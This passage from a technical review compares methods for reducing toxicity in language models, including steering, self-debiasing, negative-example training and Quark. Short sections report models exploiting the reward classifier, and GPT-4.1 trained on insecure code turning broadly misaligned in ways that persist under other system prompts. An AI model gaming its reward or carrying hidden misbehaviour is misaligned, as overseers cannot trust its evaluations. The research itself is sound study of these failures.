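To put the two tasks on the same scale, the table converts toxicity probability to a rate per continuation, assuming every prompt is equally risky, and counts a negative continuation as a failure in the sentiment task. The other methods come from the same experiments. "Further training" means clean-text training on the least toxic web documents for the toxicity task, and the same procedure with the most positive documents for the sentiment task.

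| Method | Toxicity probability | Toxic continuations | Reduction in toxic continuations | Negative continuations | Reduction in negative continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 2.9% | – | 50.0% | – |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 2.5% | 15% | 20.2% | 60% |
| Further training | 0.360 | 1.8% | 39% | 22.8% | 54% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.97% | 66% | 14.0% | 72% |
| Anti-expert alone | 0.191 | 0.84% | 71% | 39.3% | 21% |
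| Expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 0.55% | 81% | 5.5% | 89% |

The anti-expert alone removed 71 per cent of the toxic continuations but only 21 per cent of the negative ones. The expert alone removed 15 per cent of the toxic continuations and 60 per cent of the negative ones. Imitating good examples thus worked much better for promoting an attribute than for suppressing one.

This agrees with the theoretical argument that a "non-toxic" label carries little information. Non-toxic text is much like ordinary text, so a model of it adds little, while a model of toxic text differs sharply from a model of ordinary text. Positive text also differs from ordinary text, and steering away from negative text can produce text that is only neutral. Liu and colleagues conclude that steering away from negative sentiment doesn't guide the model strongly enough towards positive sentiment.

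GeDi and the full version of DExperts use both kinds of example, so they have a model of what to avoid. With such a model, the gap between the tasks was much smaller, and suppressing toxicity was only slightly harder than promoting positive sentiment. GeDi removed 66 per cent of toxic continuations and 72 per cent of negative ones, while DExperts removed 81 and 89 per cent.

### How far to trust the comparison

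Converting between scales changes the size of these effects but is unlikely to have caused the reversal, because Liu and colleagues scored the expert and the anti-expert the same way within each task. The exact percentages for toxicity are less certain because prompts aren't equally risky.

A more serious problem is that the two single-model tests aren't equivalent. Liu and colleagues tested the anti-expert alone by using it to steer GPT-2 Large, but tested the expert alone by generating text directly from it. They don't report a matching test, which would steer GPT-2 Large towards the expert, with the base model taking the anti-expert's place. Steering at a strength of 2 exaggerates the difference between two models, so a non-toxic expert used that way might have done better.

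The experts also differed in their training data. The non-toxic expert learned from about 1.4 million news-site comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the toxic expert from 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The sentiment experts each learned from fewer than 5,000 film reviews. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on similar comments slightly raised toxicity, so the non-toxic expert's weak result may be due more to the rudeness of comment sections than to clean examples being of little use.

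Further training avoids this problem because it used web documents in both tasks. It removed 39 per cent of toxic continuations and 54 per cent of negative ones, even though it used 63 million tokens of non-toxic documents and only 13 million of positive ones. The anti-expert alone still did better than further training on toxicity and worse on sentiment. The reversal therefore still appears when the training material changes, though it is weaker.

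Liu and colleagues used a strength of 2 for the anti-expert alone in both tasks, but 3.2 for the combined sentiment experts. Some of the rise from 61 to 94 per cent positive may therefore come from stronger steering rather than from adding the expert.

The choice of classifiers may also have inflated both sets of results, because the experts may have learned some of the same patterns as the classifiers used to evaluate them. The sentiment classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the sentiment experts. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also supplied the comments used to train the toxicity experts.

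### Fluency, size and running cost

DExperts raised perplexity less than GeDi did on both tasks. On the toxicity task, using the anti-expert alone raised perplexity much more than using the expert and anti-expert together. This suggests that clean examples help mainly by keeping the text natural while the anti-expert removes toxicity.

| Method | Perplexity in the toxicity test | Perplexity in the positive-sentiment test | Seconds per continuation |
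|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 25.5 | 29.3 | 0.09 |
| Further training | 31.2 | 30.5 | 0.09 |
| DExperts | 32.4 | 45.8 | 0.33 |
| DExperts, anti-expert alone | 52.0 | 46.0 | 0.25 |
| GeDi | 60.0 | 58.4 | 0.28 |
| PPLM | 32.6 | 142.1 | 25.4 |

Liu and colleagues measured the times during the toxicity test, with continuations of up to 20 tokens. Further training takes compute in advance but adds no time to generation, whereas the decoding methods add time to every token.

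Generating directly from the positive film-review expert gave a perplexity of 64.3, because it tended to turn every continuation towards films. Krause and colleagues found the same fault in conditional models. CTRL, by contrast, wrote positive continuations for only 62 per cent of neutral prompts, even with its Reviews label and a five-star rating. Liu and colleagues suggest that its training on Amazon reviews didn't carry over to other kinds of text, so it behaved like an ordinary language model outside reviews.

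The experts don't have to be large. DExperts with the smallest GPT-2 experts reached a toxicity probability of 0.118, slightly better than the 0.128 with large experts, although perplexity rose to 38.2. The sentiment results were almost the same at every expert size.

DExperts also needed little toxic text. Trained on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor, it reached roughly the same expected maximum toxicity as GeDi. This is useful because a developer who wants to suppress a particular kind of abuse may have only a few hundred examples of it.

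The experts also do not have to be built from the model they steer. Liu and colleagues applied the same GPT-2 experts to Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's service. They could see the probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but toxicity probability still fell from 0.515 to 0.111. Under the equal-risk assumption, this means the rate fell to about a sixth of the original.

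### Steering against the prompt

Promoting an attribute works much less well when the prompt makes the opposite attribute likely. Liu and colleagues selected 2,500 prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2 Large's continuations were negative, and tried to steer the model towards positive text.

| Method | Positive continuations from negative prompts |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0% |
| Anti-expert alone | 4% |
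| PPLM | 9% |
| Further training on positive text | 14% |
| CTRL | 19% |
| GeDi | 27% |
| Expert and anti-expert | 36% |
| Positive expert alone | 44% |

The full method wrote positive continuations 94 per cent of the time after neutral prompts, but only 36 per cent of the time here. The expert alone did better, but its text had high perplexity and tended to be about films. A model whose output depends less on the prompt can more easily contradict the prompt's sentiment.

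Steering from positive to negative text was easier. On prompts that nearly always led to positive text, DExperts produced negative continuations 64 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to derail a positive passage than to turn a negative one positive. If so, the difficulty of promoting an attribute can depend on the attribute, even when the method and the amount of training data are almost the same.

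These results suggest that the toxicity test was comparatively easy, since all of its prompts were non-toxic and most of the original continuations were clean. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* re-tested DExperts with GPT-2 Large on 1,199 of the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. DExperts lowered the share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations was toxic only from 0.639 to 0.562.

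That test used a temperature of 0.1. Temperature divides the token scores before the softmax, and a low value makes the model choose its most probable token almost every time. This leaves a method that shifts probability between tokens less room to change the output, so the weak result may partly reflect the setting. The two experiments still suggest that a prompt that pulls against the steering can matter as much as whether the steering adds or removes an attribute.

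### Why PPLM's success didn't repeat

PPLM had the lowest toxicity of the methods that Gehman and colleagues compared in 2020, with a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts. A year later, Liu and colleagues measured 0.518 for PPLM, compared with 0.520 for the unmodified model. The number of samples probably explains much of this difference, since the 2020 test used ten continuations per prompt and the 2021 test used 25.

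The table estimates what each test's result would have been with the other number of samples, using the worst-of-25 formula with the exponent changed to 10 where needed.

| Test | Toxic continuations | Toxicity probability with 10 samples | Toxicity probability with 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in 2020 | 2.6% | 0.23 (estimated) | 0.48 |
| PPLM in 2020 | 1.8% | 0.17 | 0.37 (estimated) |
| GPT-2 Large in 2021 | 2.9% | 0.25 (estimated) | 0.520 |
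| PPLM in 2021 | 2.9% | 0.25 (estimated) | 0.518 |

The published figures for 2020, 0.48 without PPLM and 0.17 with it, are based on different numbers of samples, so they overstate how much toxicity PPLM removed. With ten samples for both, the comparison would be about 0.23 against 0.17, or just over a quarter fewer toxic continuations. The real reduction could be larger if the risk is concentrated on certain prompts.

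The number of samples can't explain everything, because PPLM in 2021 did no better than the model it was steering. Several other things had changed:

- Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and had to retrain PPLM's classifier to fit it. Gehman and colleagues used the classifier that Dathathri and colleagues had released.
- Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling. Gehman and colleagues followed the original detoxification set-up, in which Dathathri and colleagues drew each token from the ten most probable, a choice that may itself exclude some toxic words.
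- Liu and colleagues chose the step size and the number of steps by testing only twenty prompts, and evaluated PPLM on 1,000 prompts, compared with 10,000 in 2020.

No one has published a test that changes these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. In 2021, PPLM raised perplexity from 25.5 to 32.6, so it did change the text, but it didn't make the text less toxic.

PPLM failed at promotion in the same experiments. It raised the share of positive continuations after neutral prompts only from 50 to 53 per cent, and a few very unnatural continuations pushed the average perplexity to 142. PPLM was too slow for Liu and colleagues to search for better settings on the sentiment task, taking 270 times as long as the unmodified model. They also list no step for choosing the best of several texts, which had contributed much of PPLM's original success with sentiment. PPLM's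 poor results are therefore better evidence that it is sensitive to its settings than that suppression is especially hard.

### Steering a model with its own predictions

DExperts needs a separately trained anti-expert. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) uses the base model as the anti-expert instead. Its method, self-debiasing, runs the model twice at each step, once on the ordinary text and once with an added instruction that encourages the unwanted behaviour. It then lowers the probability of every token that the instruction made more likely.

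Suppose "her" has a probability of 52 per cent after "he grabbed", and 80 per cent with an instruction to write threatening text. The increase suggests that "her" is likely to lead towards a threat, so self-debiasing lowers its probability. Developers don't have to collect toxic comments or train a second model, and they can change the target by rewriting the instruction. The method requires one extra pass through the model for each kind of behaviour they want to avoid.

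Self-debiasing suits suppression because it prompts the model for the unwanted text, which is distinctive, and then steers generation away from it. The method requires a model that can recognize such text from a description. Schick and colleagues found that large models can do this, and call the skill self-diagnosis. However, they tested their proposals on only two English datasets. They report that self-debiasing reduces bias but does not eliminate it, and advise against relying on it alone.

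*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* measured this skill more recently by asking language models to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B flagged every toxic statement, but also 53 per cent of the harmless ones. The instruction-tuned version also flagged every toxic statement, but only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Methods that rely on a model's own judgement should therefore work much better on today's assistants than on the older models used in most of these experiments.

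The same paper builds a detoxification method on that judgement. The model writes freely and then lists the expressions in its output that it classifies as toxic. During later generation, the system checks each new word against this list. If a word matches, the model judges whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it before continuing. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten sentences to the originals.

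They measured the results after this training, using 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen.

| Model | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 20.0% | 1.85 | 4.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 21.5% | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 8.0% | 5.38 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 13.7% | 2.11 | 4.82 |

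The finished models need no checks during generation, so they take no extra computation to run. The figures measure how useful the rewritten pairs are for training, not how well the word-by-word correction works on its own. Every model's worst output still scored above 90 per cent for toxicity. Perplexity more than doubled in two of the four models, but it started so low that the original models may have been writing very predictable text.

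### Searching for a less toxic continuation

*Test-Time Detoxification* introduces TIDE, a method that changes neither the model nor its next-token probabilities directly. It adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. TIDE generates a continuation and scores it with Perspective. If the score is 0.5 or more, it adds random noise to the embeddings several times, generates a continuation from each noisy copy and scores those too. It then estimates which direction raises toxicity:

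g = average of [noise × (score with noise − score without noise) / μ]

Here μ is the size of the noise. A direction's weight is positive if it raises the score and negative if it lowers the score. TIDE moves the embeddings a fixed distance against g and repeats the process, up to ten times, until the continuation scores below 0.5. The changes are so small that converting the embeddings back to text gives exactly the original prompt.

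The researchers compared TIDE with older methods, including RAD and SASA, on the 1,199 challenging prompts. RAD uses a trained reward model to score candidate tokens during generation, and a setting called β controls its strength. SASA finds a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's own representations and shifts probability away from the toxic side. The researchers used each method to generate three continuations per prompt with GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1.

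| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 62.1% | 0.579 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 12.0% | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 4.6% | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.156 | 5.53 |

TIDE almost eliminated continuations above the threshold on the hardest prompts, at about the same perplexity as the weaker setting of RAD. At face value, this is the strongest suppression result of any method here, but only TIDE had access to the test's own classifier. It stops when Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and the test counts scores above 0.5 from Perspective.

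TIDE does less well on average maximum toxicity. Its score of 0.156 is slightly higher than that of RAD's stronger setting, and higher than the 0.116 for DeStein, a method that changes internal activations. TIDE stops once a continuation falls under the threshold, so it doesn't reduce toxicity further. When scored with Detoxify, which TIDE hadn't used during its search, its outputs were still less toxic than those of the other methods at comparable perplexity. This suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from exploiting Perspective's quirks.

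Drawing many ordinary samples and keeping the least toxic might achieve much of the same effect. With GPT-2 Large, TIDE made eight noisy copies per round and needed 3.17 rounds on average, so it generated and scored almost 30 continuations to find an acceptable one. The comparison doesn't include choosing from 30 ordinary samples, so it doesn't show how much the estimated direction adds to having many attempts and a classifier. A fair test would use a temperature above 0.1, because ordinary samples at 0.1 would resemble one another.

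TIDE also worked on the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B. At a temperature of 1, it used several continuations for each evaluation to reduce the effect of chance. No continuations crossed the threshold, but this method took more computation. Even at a low temperature, the search took up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

The reported results cover toxicity and perplexity but not repetition. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 is close to greedy decoding, so the text is likely to loop, and a method could score well by replacing a toxic continuation with a repetitive one.

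## Experiments that train on examples of what not to write

Steering with an anti-expert adds computation to every token a model generates. Training on negative examples aims to put the same information into the model's weights, so that generation needs little or no extra computation. Results have been mixed. Quark, the method of Lu and colleagues, lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035, compared with 0.128 for DExperts. But another group's re-run of Quark reached only 0.118, and simpler penalties have sometimes done no better than training on clean replies.

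### What each loss does to an unwanted word

Suppose again that a model continues "The film was" with "good" 70 per cent of the time, "slow" 25 per cent and "trash" 5 per cent, and that a developer marks "trash" as unwanted. If the developer just reverses the ordinary training step, most of the probability that "trash" loses goes to the most probable word, "good", which is called the squeezing effect.

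Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues devised to reduce repetition, pushes more gently. It adds a penalty for unwanted tokens, with a weight α, to the ordinary penalty for wanted ones:

loss = −log p(wanted token) − α × log(1 − p(unwanted token))

With "trash" at 5 per cent, the second penalty is only 0.05 before weighting.

CRINGE compares the unwanted token with an alternative. A negative example doesn't show what the right word would have been, so Adolphs and colleagues draw an alternative at random from the model's own most probable tokens, leaving out the unwanted one. The penalty depends on the scores, z, of the two tokens:

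loss = log(1 + exp(z of unwanted token − z of alternative))

This equals log(1 + p(unwanted) / p(alternative)). The draw gives "good" about three times in four, and the penalty is 0.07. Otherwise it gives "slow", and the penalty is 0.18.

The table shows how one step of size 1 changes each word's score, assuming training adjusts the scores directly. The CRINGE column averages over the two possible alternatives.

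| Word | Reversed training | Unlikelihood | CRINGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +0.70 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| slow | +0.25 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| trash | −0.95 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Unlikelihood has little effect on a word that is already rare. A larger α can make up for that, but it doesn't change how the loss affects the alternatives. Unlikelihood raises "good" almost three times as much as "slow", while CRINGE raises them almost equally, so in theory CRINGE should concentrate the distribution less. But CRINGE relies on the model's top choices being acceptable, which they may not be after an abusive prompt. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reasonably good model to begin with.

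If the unwanted word were "good", at 70 per cent, unlikelihood would push it down 14 times as hard as it pushes "trash". This makes the loss well suited to reducing repetition, where the unwanted word is usually the most probable one. Welleck and colleagues also derive a side effect. With α at 1, once the unwanted token's probability passes one half, the combined loss raises the probability of every other token, including wrong ones.

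Director leaves the choice between "good" and "slow" to the language model. Arora and colleagues give the network a second output layer, or head, that estimates for each possible next token the probability, q, that the text would be acceptable with that token in it. The two heads share the rest of the network, and Director multiplies their results:

new p(token) ∝ p(token) × q(token)^γ

With γ at 1, and a q of 0.95 for "good" and "slow" but 0.1 for "trash", the new probabilities are 73 per cent for "good", 26 per cent for "slow" and 0.6 per cent for "trash". "Good" is still 2.8 times as probable as "slow".

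The classifier head also learns as readily from rare words as from common ones. If it gives "trash" a q of 0.5 and the label is "unwanted", the penalty is 0.69, whatever probability the language model gives the word. However, each training token provides a label for only one of the tens of thousands of words the head has to rate. Arora and colleagues got better results by also training the head to keep its other ratings near 0.5.

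### Replies to abusive messages

People often answer abuse with abuse online, and a chatbot trained on their conversations learns to do the same. Adolphs and colleagues tested whether training on negative examples could stop this behaviour in BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter dialogue model trained on Reddit. They trained it further on comments and dialogue that annotators had labelled as safe or unsafe, then had it reply to toxic Wikipedia comments.

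A classifier labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. To check that the model could still hold an ordinary conversation, the researchers also measured F1, the word overlap between its replies and a human's, on a separate set of harmless chats.

| Method | Replies classified as safe | F1 on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BlenderBot | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 15.4 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 15.5 |
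| Reranker | 74.6% | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The reranker picks the best of several finished replies. FUDGE and PACER use a separate classifier to steer each token, and PACER also reranks the finished replies. All three leave BlenderBot's weights unchanged and did worse than the methods that trained the model on negative examples.

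In the repeated form of CRINGE, the trained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and training is repeated with these replies added to the data. The same classifier also scored the test, so part of the rise from 94.5 to 99.9 per cent may come from the model learning what that particular classifier scores highly. Adolphs and colleagues also checked the models with Perspective, which was not used in training, and report that CRINGE did well there too.

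The F1 score can't detect whether a model is giving a stock answer to abuse, which is one possible shortcut. In three published sample exchanges, CRINGE's reply always begins "I'm sorry", and one goes on to mention a pet cat. An apology may be the right response to an insult, but the test doesn't measure how varied the replies were.

In Arora and colleagues' own test on the same task, Director raised the share of replies that a classifier rated safe from 61 to 90 per cent. Director took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the unmodified model and 2.0 for FUDGE. When they froze the language model and trained only the classifier head, the share of safe replies reached only 78 per cent. Human judges also found Director much safer than the unmodified model, but they rated far fewer replies safe than the classifier did. They considered 107 of 150 Director replies safe (71 per cent),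 compared with 54 of 150 from the unmodified model (36 per cent).

The methods also reduced contradictions. Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot on examples of contradictory replies, and the share of its replies that a classifier labelled contradictory fell from 21 per cent to 8 per cent with unlikelihood training and to 3.5 per cent with repeated CRINGE training.

### Bad replies compared with good ones

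The CRINGE experiment didn't include a model trained on the safe replies alone, so it didn't show how much the unsafe ones contributed. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) include that comparison in *Click*. They used a 365-million-parameter BlenderBot and conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They measured toxicity probability over 25 replies per prompt.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs (dist-2) |
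|---|---|---|---|
| Training on safe replies only | 0.450 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 6.3 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 9.1 | 0.42 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 8.9 | 0.40 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Director | 0.164 | 7.9 | 0.26 |
| Click | 0.084 | 6.5 | 0.49 |

In this experiment, adding unsafe replies through unlikelihood or CRINGE barely improved on training with safe replies alone. CRINGE's score of 0.437 appears to conflict with its earlier results mostly because the two experiments were scored differently. If every prompt were equally risky, 0.437 would mean that 2.3 per cent of replies were toxic and 97.7 per cent were safe, slightly better than the 94.5 per cent that one round of CRINGE achieved in the other experiment. The same conversion gives 97.6 per cent for training on safe replies alone.

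Safe replies are probably better training material than clean web text, because a polite answer to an insult shows the model how to respond when insulted, which a harmless web page doesn't. This may be why clean examples worked so well here but did little for GPT-2.

GeDi and Director probably owe some of their low scores to monotony, since their 25 replies to each prompt resembled one another.

Click itself trains on pairs of the model's own replies. It generates 20 replies to each prompt and has a classifier mark them as toxic or not. It then pairs each toxic reply with a harmless one and adds a penalty based on the probabilities of the two complete replies:

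loss = max(0, γ + log p(toxic reply) − log p(harmless reply))

Zheng and colleagues set γ to 20 for this task. If the toxic reply has a log-probability of −25 and the harmless one −30, the penalty is 25. The penalty shrinks as the harmless reply's log-probability rises relative to the toxic one's, and reaches zero once it is higher by 20. The pair then stops changing the model, whereas reversed training has no such stopping point.

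Click pairs each toxic reply with the most probable harmless reply among those less probable than the toxic one. When Zheng and colleagues picked the harmless reply at random instead, toxicity probability rose from 0.084 to 0.105, and when they picked the least probable one, it rose to 0.200. They argue that a very improbable reply is often badly written, so pairing it with a toxic reply teaches the model about fluency rather than toxicity.

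Working on whole replies may also help because most words in an offensive reply are inoffensive. Unlikelihood and CRINGE penalize every token of a toxic reply, including words like "you" and "are". Click only requires the whole reply to become less probable, which training can achieve by making the few offensive words less probable. However, as in repeated CRINGE, the same classifier labelled the training replies and scored the test.

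Negative examples also helped Click add an attribute. Zheng and colleagues used Click to train GPT-2 Large to write positive text, then tested it on prompts that nearly always led to negative text. It wrote positive continuations 86 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained only on positive film reviews and 36 per cent for DExperts. The sentiment classifier that scored the test had also labelled Click's training samples, an advantage the older methods lacked. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that pairs of good and bad examples are useful in general, not just for suppression.

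### Penalizing bad text or merely not imitating it

A developer can also leave unwanted text in the training data without training the model to imitate or avoid it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) compares this with penalizing such text. Both are versions of an approach the paper calls SLUNG. The masked version sets the loss on toxic sentences to zero but keeps them as context for what follows. The unlikelihood version penalizes the most clearly toxic sentences.

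The researchers applied both versions of SLUNG to the last 4 billion tokens of training of OLMo 1B, a small open model whose original data had been filtered for toxicity. About 5 per cent of those tokens came from Reddit posts that the filter had rejected. A model trained in the ordinary way to imitate all the tokens, including these posts, became much more toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG produced far less toxic text than this model, and their internal states separated toxic comments from harmless ones better.

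The models predicted unseen, harmless Reddit text less well after training with the unlikelihood penalty (perplexity 17.9) than with masking (17.1). The researchers suggest that penalizing toxic Reddit posts pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. They also found unlikelihood more sensitive to a classifier's mistakes. When a classifier wrongly flags a normal sentence, masking only loses a training example, while the penalty trains the model to avoid normal text.

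In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on answers about invented authors and tried to stop it from writing the authors' names. The unmodified model used a name in 57.5 per cent of its answers, mostly by copying it from the question. That share fell to 34.3 per cent with ordinary training, 4.1 per cent when the names were masked and 1.5 per cent when they were penalized. Masking achieved most of the reduction without a penalty, apparently because the words after a masked name taught the model other ways to build the sentence, such as starting with "she".

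Masking can only prevent a model from learning something new, so it would do little for a model like GPT-2, which has already learned to write insults.

### Quark, step by step

Quark combines labels with the model's own samples. Lu and colleagues started from GPT-2 Large and 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective to compute a reward, which is high for harmless text and low for toxic text. The method repeats these steps:

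1. The model writes a continuation of each prompt, and Perspective scores it. The result joins a growing pool of samples.
2. Quark sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into five equal groups, or quantiles. Each group has its own label, from worst to best.
3. The model trains on samples from all five groups, with the group's label in front of each. A KL penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original GPT-2.
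4. The model writes new continuations with the "best" label in front, and the cycle starts again.

The training objective for each sample is:

log p(continuation | prompt, label) − β × (KL divergence from the original model, summed over tokens)

Quark trains the model to imitate toxic samples rather than penalizing them, but it puts them after a different label from the "best" one. The finished model always generates text after the "best" label.

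Sorting by rank avoids the weakness of an ordinary "non-toxic" label, which carries only about 0.03 nats per text. Quark's best group always contains a fifth of the samples, so ignoring its label can raise the loss by up to 1.6 nats per text, even if hardly any of the samples are toxic. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that using more, smaller groups lowered toxicity further but made the text slightly worse.

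On the 10,000 non-toxic test prompts, Quark reached a toxicity probability of 0.035. For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained a model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it reached 0.044. On short-story prompts, which Quark had not seen in training, its toxicity probability was 0.018, compared with 0.610 for unmodified GPT-2 and 0.156 for DExperts.

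Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the KL penalty had little effect, lowering toxicity probability from 0.035 to 0.031 and raising perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3. Without fresh samples, toxicity probability rose sharply to 0.183, because all the samples came from the original GPT-2 and the pool never improved.

Training on the best group alone lowered toxicity probability to 0.014, though part of that gain may come from the loss of variety described earlier, with distinct word pairs falling to 0.43. Training on the same group without labels gave a much higher toxicity probability, 0.146. This is puzzling, since a label that is the same on every training text carries no information, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

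### Scoring every token

Quark gives a whole continuation one reward, although one word may be responsible for it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, score each token by how much it changes a classifier's opinion of the text so far:

reward = f(p(non-toxic | text with the token) − p(non-toxic | text before it))

Here f is a function that maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier gives "You are" a 95 per cent chance of being non-toxic, "You are a" 94 per cent and "You are a moron" 10 per cent. Adding "a" barely changes the probability, so "moron" accounts for nearly all of the drop.

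Training directly on these rewards made the model's output less varied and eventually made the model worse at its task, because it learned the classifier's scoring patterns. The method, called TOLE, therefore sorts the rewards into bands and adds random noise within each band. The model can still learn that one token is much better than another, but not small differences in reward that may be quirks of the classifier. Li and colleagues warn that a model may still exploit a simple classifier.

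Li and colleagues trained TOLE's reward classifier on public comments and used Perspective only to evaluate the results. TOLE reached a toxicity probability of 0.105 on the standard test.

### How much of Quark's lead survives

Lu and colleagues used Perspective both as Quark's reward and to evaluate it, while DExperts was trained on labelled comments without Perspective scores. Li and colleagues' re-run suggests how much this difference matters. Quark reached 0.118 and PPO 0.130, about the same as the 0.128 for DExperts.

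Li and colleagues don't specify which classifier rewarded Quark in the re-run, though it was probably the one they used for TOLE. If so, most of Quark's lead over DExperts came from training with the same classifier that scored the test. Less careful tuning could also explain some of the difference.

Quark's advantage in fluency is also uncertain. Its lead over DExperts is smaller than the published perplexities suggest, because the two papers started from different baselines. In Li and colleagues' re-run, Quark's perplexity was 17.2, which would be about 50% above Lu and colleagues' baseline if both groups measured perplexity the same way.

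The choice of judge also affects the comparison between suppression and promotion. Both groups trained their models to write positive text as well, using the same neutral prompts. The table shows how much each method reduced failures compared with unmodified GPT-2 Large. It again converts toxicity probability to a rate per continuation, assuming that every prompt is equally risky.

| Method | Reduction in toxic continuations | Reduction in negative continuations |
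|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 81% | 89% |
| PPO, 2022 test | 94% | 88% |
| Quark, 2022 test | 95% | 90% |
| Quark, 2024 re-run | 83% | 91% |
| TOLE | 85% | 94% |

In Lu and colleagues' test of Quark, suppressing toxicity was slightly easier than promoting positive sentiment. It also harmed fluency less, raising perplexity by 10 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for positive sentiment. This agrees with the theoretical argument that removing a rare attribute requires only a small change to the model.

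Sentiment is again the easier task in the 2024 results, but this comparison isn't quite even either. The sentiment reward and the sentiment judge were both trained on the same collection of film reviews, which may have helped sentiment more than the looser connection between Jigsaw's comments and Perspective helped toxicity. The differences are small in both directions, so results from this kind of training give little sign that suppression is inherently harder. How closely the reward resembles the judge seems to matter at least as much as whether the task is to add or suppress an attribute.

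### Warnings that teach what they warn against

All these methods mark bad text in a way that the training procedure acts on. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether a warning in the text itself would have the same effect, using computer code instead of toxic language. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on a mix of ordinary clean code and insecure code under comments such as "DO NOT USE". He then asked it for programs that could be written securely or insecurely.

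| Training data | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% |
| Clean code only | 10.0% |
| Indirect mentions of insecure code | 23.3% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Insecure code without warnings | 83.3% |

The warnings provided almost no protection. Asking the trained model to write secure code, or to act as a security expert, didn't help either.

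This happens because ordinary training applies the penalty −log p to every token, which makes both the warning and the code after it more probable. The procedure does not treat "DO NOT USE" as an instruction. Every output of the model trained on warnings contained a warning, so the model had learned to write the warning and the code together.

Enkhbayar calls the results with and without warnings statistically indistinguishable, but his test was so small that it could have detected only a large difference. All six percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, or 23 insecure outputs against 25. The rise from 16.7 to 76.7 per cent is the stronger result, though it comes from one small model and one kind of content. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) reported a similar effect for facts in *Negation Neglect*, where models trained on documents that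 flag a claim as false came to behave as if it were true.

Korbak and colleagues' "bad" marker is also just text in front of unwanted sentences, and it worked well. But they trained with a "good" marker too, and put it in front of everything the model wrote afterwards. Enkhbayar's model had no such marker to keep it from reproducing what it had learned.

Words in the training data can also help if the model learns to respond to them rather than write them. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on toxic replies to posts in a Reddit debating forum, with an instruction in the prompt asking for such a reply, and left the instruction out at test time. Four of the five instructions they tried lowered the harassment score compared with training that didn't ask for toxicity. Blunt requests, such as one for a "very mean and disrespectful response", worked better than milder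 ones, and an irrelevant instruction such as "Answer in English" worked less well.

A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the rudeness, so training does less to make the model rude in general. The toxic behaviour is still in the model, however, and other prompts may bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related case. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, and adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training reduces this in standard tests. But models trained this way still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a benign one.

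### Penalties that teach what they forbid

A penalty in the loss makes text less probable, at least in the context where training applies it. But the model has to recognize a text to make it less probable, and in principle it could use that knowledge in other contexts. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tests experimentally whether this can happen.

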